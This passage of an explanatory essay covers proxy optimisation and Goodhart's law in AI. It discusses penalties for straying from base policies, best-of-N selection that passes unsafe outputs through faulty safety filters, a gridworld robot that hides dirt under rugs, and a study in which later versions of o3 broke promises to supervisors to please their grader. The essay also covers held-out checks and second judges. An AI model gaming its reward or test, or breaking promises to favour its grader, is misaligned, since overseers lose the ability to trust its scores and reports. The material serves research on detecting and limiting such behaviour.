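| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88, even though answer 3, which has the highest score, is the worst of the three. The correlation is high because answer 3 is rare and hardly affects it.

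How much harm this does depends on how strongly the score influences the choice. A common form of training multiplies each answer's frequency by e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger selection.

| Selection | Share of answer 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 |
| λ = 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

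Mild selection helps because it mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1. Stronger selection then replaces answer 1 with answer 3. The average score rises in every row, so a designer who watches only the score would see steady progress.

Some imperfect scores remain useful even under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to errors that depend on the goal, writing the score as the goal plus an error. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, raising the score also raises the goal. For example, if the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance, each extra point of score raises the goal by about 0.8 points. They also consider a case where very large errors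 are much more common than under a bell curve and tend to occur where the goal is low. The highest scores then consist almost entirely of error, and the goal falls towards its minimum.

For the warehouse index, a few centimetres of sensor noise resembles the first case. Failing to detect a person at all is closer to the second, because the index can then be wrong by a full metre where the danger is greatest.

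### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study the same failure in reinforcement-learning agents. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's total commute, and the proxy reward is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

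Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so this behaviour lies outside the range in which speed was a good proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore choose a *base policy*, such as a model of normal driving, and penalise the agent for reaching states and taking actions that are rare under it. They prove a lower limit on the true reward that depends on the improvement in the proxy and the distance from the base policy. The penalty has to be stronger if the proxy was only weakly correlated with the true reward under the base policy.

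They also tested a lockdown policy whose proxy left out political costs, and an insulin controller whose proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
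| Proxy, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty for unusual states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalising only unusual actions didn't help the patients in the glucose task. Each slightly smaller dose looks almost normal, but over many steps these doses push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

These results strongly support limiting optimisation, but the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. Staying close to the base policy also limits improvement, as the pandemic column shows.

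Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will break down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect proxy can still bring an improvement if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Neither argument gives a designer a usable value for the limit. In the example with three answers, finding the best λ requires the true acceptabilities, which the designer doesn't have.

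### Picking the best of many through a faulty filter

Selection can cause the same problem without any training. Suppose the warehouse robot simulates N routes, discards those that a learned safety filter marks as unsafe, and takes the remaining route with the highest predicted reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this procedure, mainly for language models that write many answers and return one, but its theory also covers complete trajectories from a fixed policy. The paper uses the term *safety hacking* for cases where the chosen output passes the filter but is unsafe.

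Assume that 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher predicted reward than every safe sample. This could happen in a warehouse, where the fastest routes may be fast because they pass close to people. The procedure then picks an unsafe route whenever the batch contains one of these, which has probability

1 − 0.99^N.

| Samples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsafe choice | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

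If the filter also admits other unsafe routes with lower rewards, the chance of an unsafe choice can only be higher. That chance approaches 100% as N grows, even if some safe samples beat some unsafe ones, as long as extremely high predicted rewards are sufficiently more common among the unsafe samples that pass the filter than among the safe ones.

A low average error doesn't prevent this, because an average weights each mistake by how often it occurs, while the procedure returns only the top-scoring sample. Wachi and colleagues prove it with a model that has two possible outputs. Suppose the unsafe one occurs once in 10,000 samples. The filter should give it a safety score of 0 but gives it 0.8, which just passes. The filter's root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors more weight, is only 0.8 × √0.0001 = 0.008. If the unsafe output also has the higher predicted reward,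 the procedure has a 95% chance of choosing it when it draws 30,000 samples. Making the unsafe output ten times rarer only raises the number of samples needed for that chance to 300,000.

Limiting the selection puts a ceiling on the damage. Let κ be the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter, and let C measure how far the final choice concentrates on a few of them. C is 1 if the program picks at random from the accepted outputs, and it grows as the choice narrows. Then

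chance of an unsafe choice ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)).

With κ = 2.5% and C = 2, the limit is about 18%, however many samples the program draws. With C = 1.1, it is about 7%. Even at C = 1, the original 2.5% remains, because limiting selection doesn't identify which outputs the filter wrongly admitted.

Wachi and colleagues' method, constrained pessimistic sampling, caps extreme rewards and spreads the choice over several accepted outputs. They first tested it on artificial data in which 39% of samples were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model made much larger random errors on the unsafe samples. Picking the highest reward raised the share of accepted choices that were unsafe from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Their method kept it between 1.5% and 2.4% across the same range. When the reward errors were equally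 small for safe and unsafe samples, picking the highest reward became completely safe by 32 samples, so drawing many samples does no harm by itself.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. The researchers took 714 prompts from three safety test sets, generated 256 answers to each, and used a separate classifier as the standard for safety. The table shows how often the chosen answer passed the filter but failed that standard.

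| Filter | Reward model | 1 sample | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

With Beaver, batches in which every accepted answer was unsafe became rarer as N grew. The increase in unsafe choices came from unsafe answers that outranked safe ones. Skywork ranked the same answers differently, and with its ranking, more samples made the choice safer. Constrained pessimistic sampling then had a worse rate (8.7%) than taking the top answer, because it weakened a ranking that was making choices safer.

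The experiment supports the mechanism, though it doesn't show that real systems approach the 99% in the worked example. The safety standard was a classifier, so some of the recorded failures may be its mistakes. The theory also doesn't cover searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as reinforcement learning does. Wachi and colleagues think such searches could amplify the filter's errors more, but they didn't test this.

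### A robot that covers up the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) builds a small environment in which the gap between proxy and goal is known exactly. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The *proxy reward* is the number of cells that a cheap sensor doesn't report as dirty. The *true reward* is the number of pieces delivered to the bin.

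Covering dirt and picking it up both raise the proxy by 1, but only delivering it raises the true reward. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered everything averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while the one that delivered dirt properly averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The proxy therefore gives nearly the same score to a clean room and a room with four rugs over the dirt.

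The fix adds a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot. This gives an exact identity over an episode:

gain in proxy = true reward + cost.

Osei trained one robot on the proxy alone and another on the proxy minus twice the cost, using one fixed layout.

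| | Proxy only | Proxy with cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The second robot behaved better, but it still delivered only two of the four pieces. Its cost of 1 without any covering means that it ended the episode with a piece it had never delivered, which contradicts Osei's description of its final policy as free of both exploits. The identity check also lists proxy gains of 2 and 3 for the two robots, which can't both be right if they started from the same layout and both finished at 23.

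The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost either. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of proper delivery. Training a robot with the demonstrations but without the cost would have shown how much each contributed to the improvement.

The experiment gives no reason to think the fix would stop an exploit that nobody had found. Suppose the robot could also push dirt into a corner outside the sensor's view. The proxy would rise by 1 while the true reward and the cost stayed at 0, so the identity would fail. So would the guarantee Osei derives from it, that the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus a cap on the cost. The cost equals the gap between the proxy and the true reward because the designer already knew every way to create one. Osei acknowledges that the identity depends on this structure.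 A useful next experiment would be to leave one of the two known exploits out of the cost and see whether the robot switches to it.

### Large models that side with their grader

A language model can learn what its grader rewards and optimise for that directly. This is hard to detect because the model still behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. The first copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second learns the reverse. If the first copy then puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second does, the model gives the grader more weight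 than the leadership.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
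| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew on average across 14 programming tests in which the grader and another party preferred different code styles, such as single or double quotes. The gap changed much less when the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, so the late version hadn't simply become more responsive to any claim about what somebody wants. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests had a style gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original.

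This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, but the trend over training comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks, and it was weaker on two of the four main tests. The late version's 9% is as worrying as its 87% for anyone who relies on a safety score, because an evaluator who saw only the honest condition would conclude that the model almost always keeps its promises.

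### What designers can do about it

One response is to keep an index out of training and use it only for checking, as SafeLife's designers ask researchers to do with their side-effect score. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how, in language-model training, the reward can keep rising after quality has begun to fall, a decline that shows up in a separate evaluation but not in the usual training charts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which, every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. The second judge makes mistakes too, but a fixed bias in either judge can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. When the scores diverge, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

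As with a hidden performance function, the agent can't learn from a held-out index, but the index becomes less independent the more it is used. If a company trains 100 versions of its robot and releases the one with the best held-out score, it is also selecting for that index's errors. It is safer to use a held-out index to decide when to stop and investigate than to choose which version to release. Højmark and colleagues describe a harder problem with language models, which is that a model that detects an evaluation and optimises for the grader's approval may score well even on an index it has never trained on.

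Using several indices can help if they make different mistakes. If two filters each wrongly admit 1% of samples, and their errors are independent, only one sample in 10,000 wrongly passes both. Reaching a 63% risk of at least one such error then takes 10,000 samples instead of 100. Two filters that use the same camera both miss the person behind the shelf, so the second adds nothing there. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models and evaluators that adapt to each other during training often end up with shared blind spots. Adding filters also rejects more good behaviour. Three independent filters that each wrongly reject 5% of safe routes together reject 14%. Averaging the indices rejects less good behaviour, but a large error in one can still outweigh the others. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining measures as a promising direction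 but leave the method to future work.

A stricter threshold works when the filter is uncertain about the unsafe cases. In Wachi and colleagues' artificial data, the unsafe samples had a safety score of 0.90 and the safe ones 0.95, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 would have removed every unsafe sample. No threshold helps when the index gives a wrong score with high confidence, such as when it reads zero beside a hidden person. In the general bounds, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the theoretical limit on the unsafe share by at most 29% but quadruples the limit on the reward lost by rejecting safe outputs. These are worst-case limits, so a designer should measure the actual trade-off before choosing a threshold.

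Testing the index again on the trained agent is the response with the most direct support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will guide, while noting that not every proxy becomes harmful. For the warehouse robot, this means measuring true distances on the routes it takes after training, especially in its best-scoring runs, where selection concentrates the errors. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs contain a hidden breach takes about 300 runs with none. Retraining changes the routes, so a company that retrains every week would have to repeat the test each time, checking about 15,600 runs a year. Ceiling cameras might make that practical for breaches of the distance rule, but not for collisions, which are far rarer and so would take many more runs to test.
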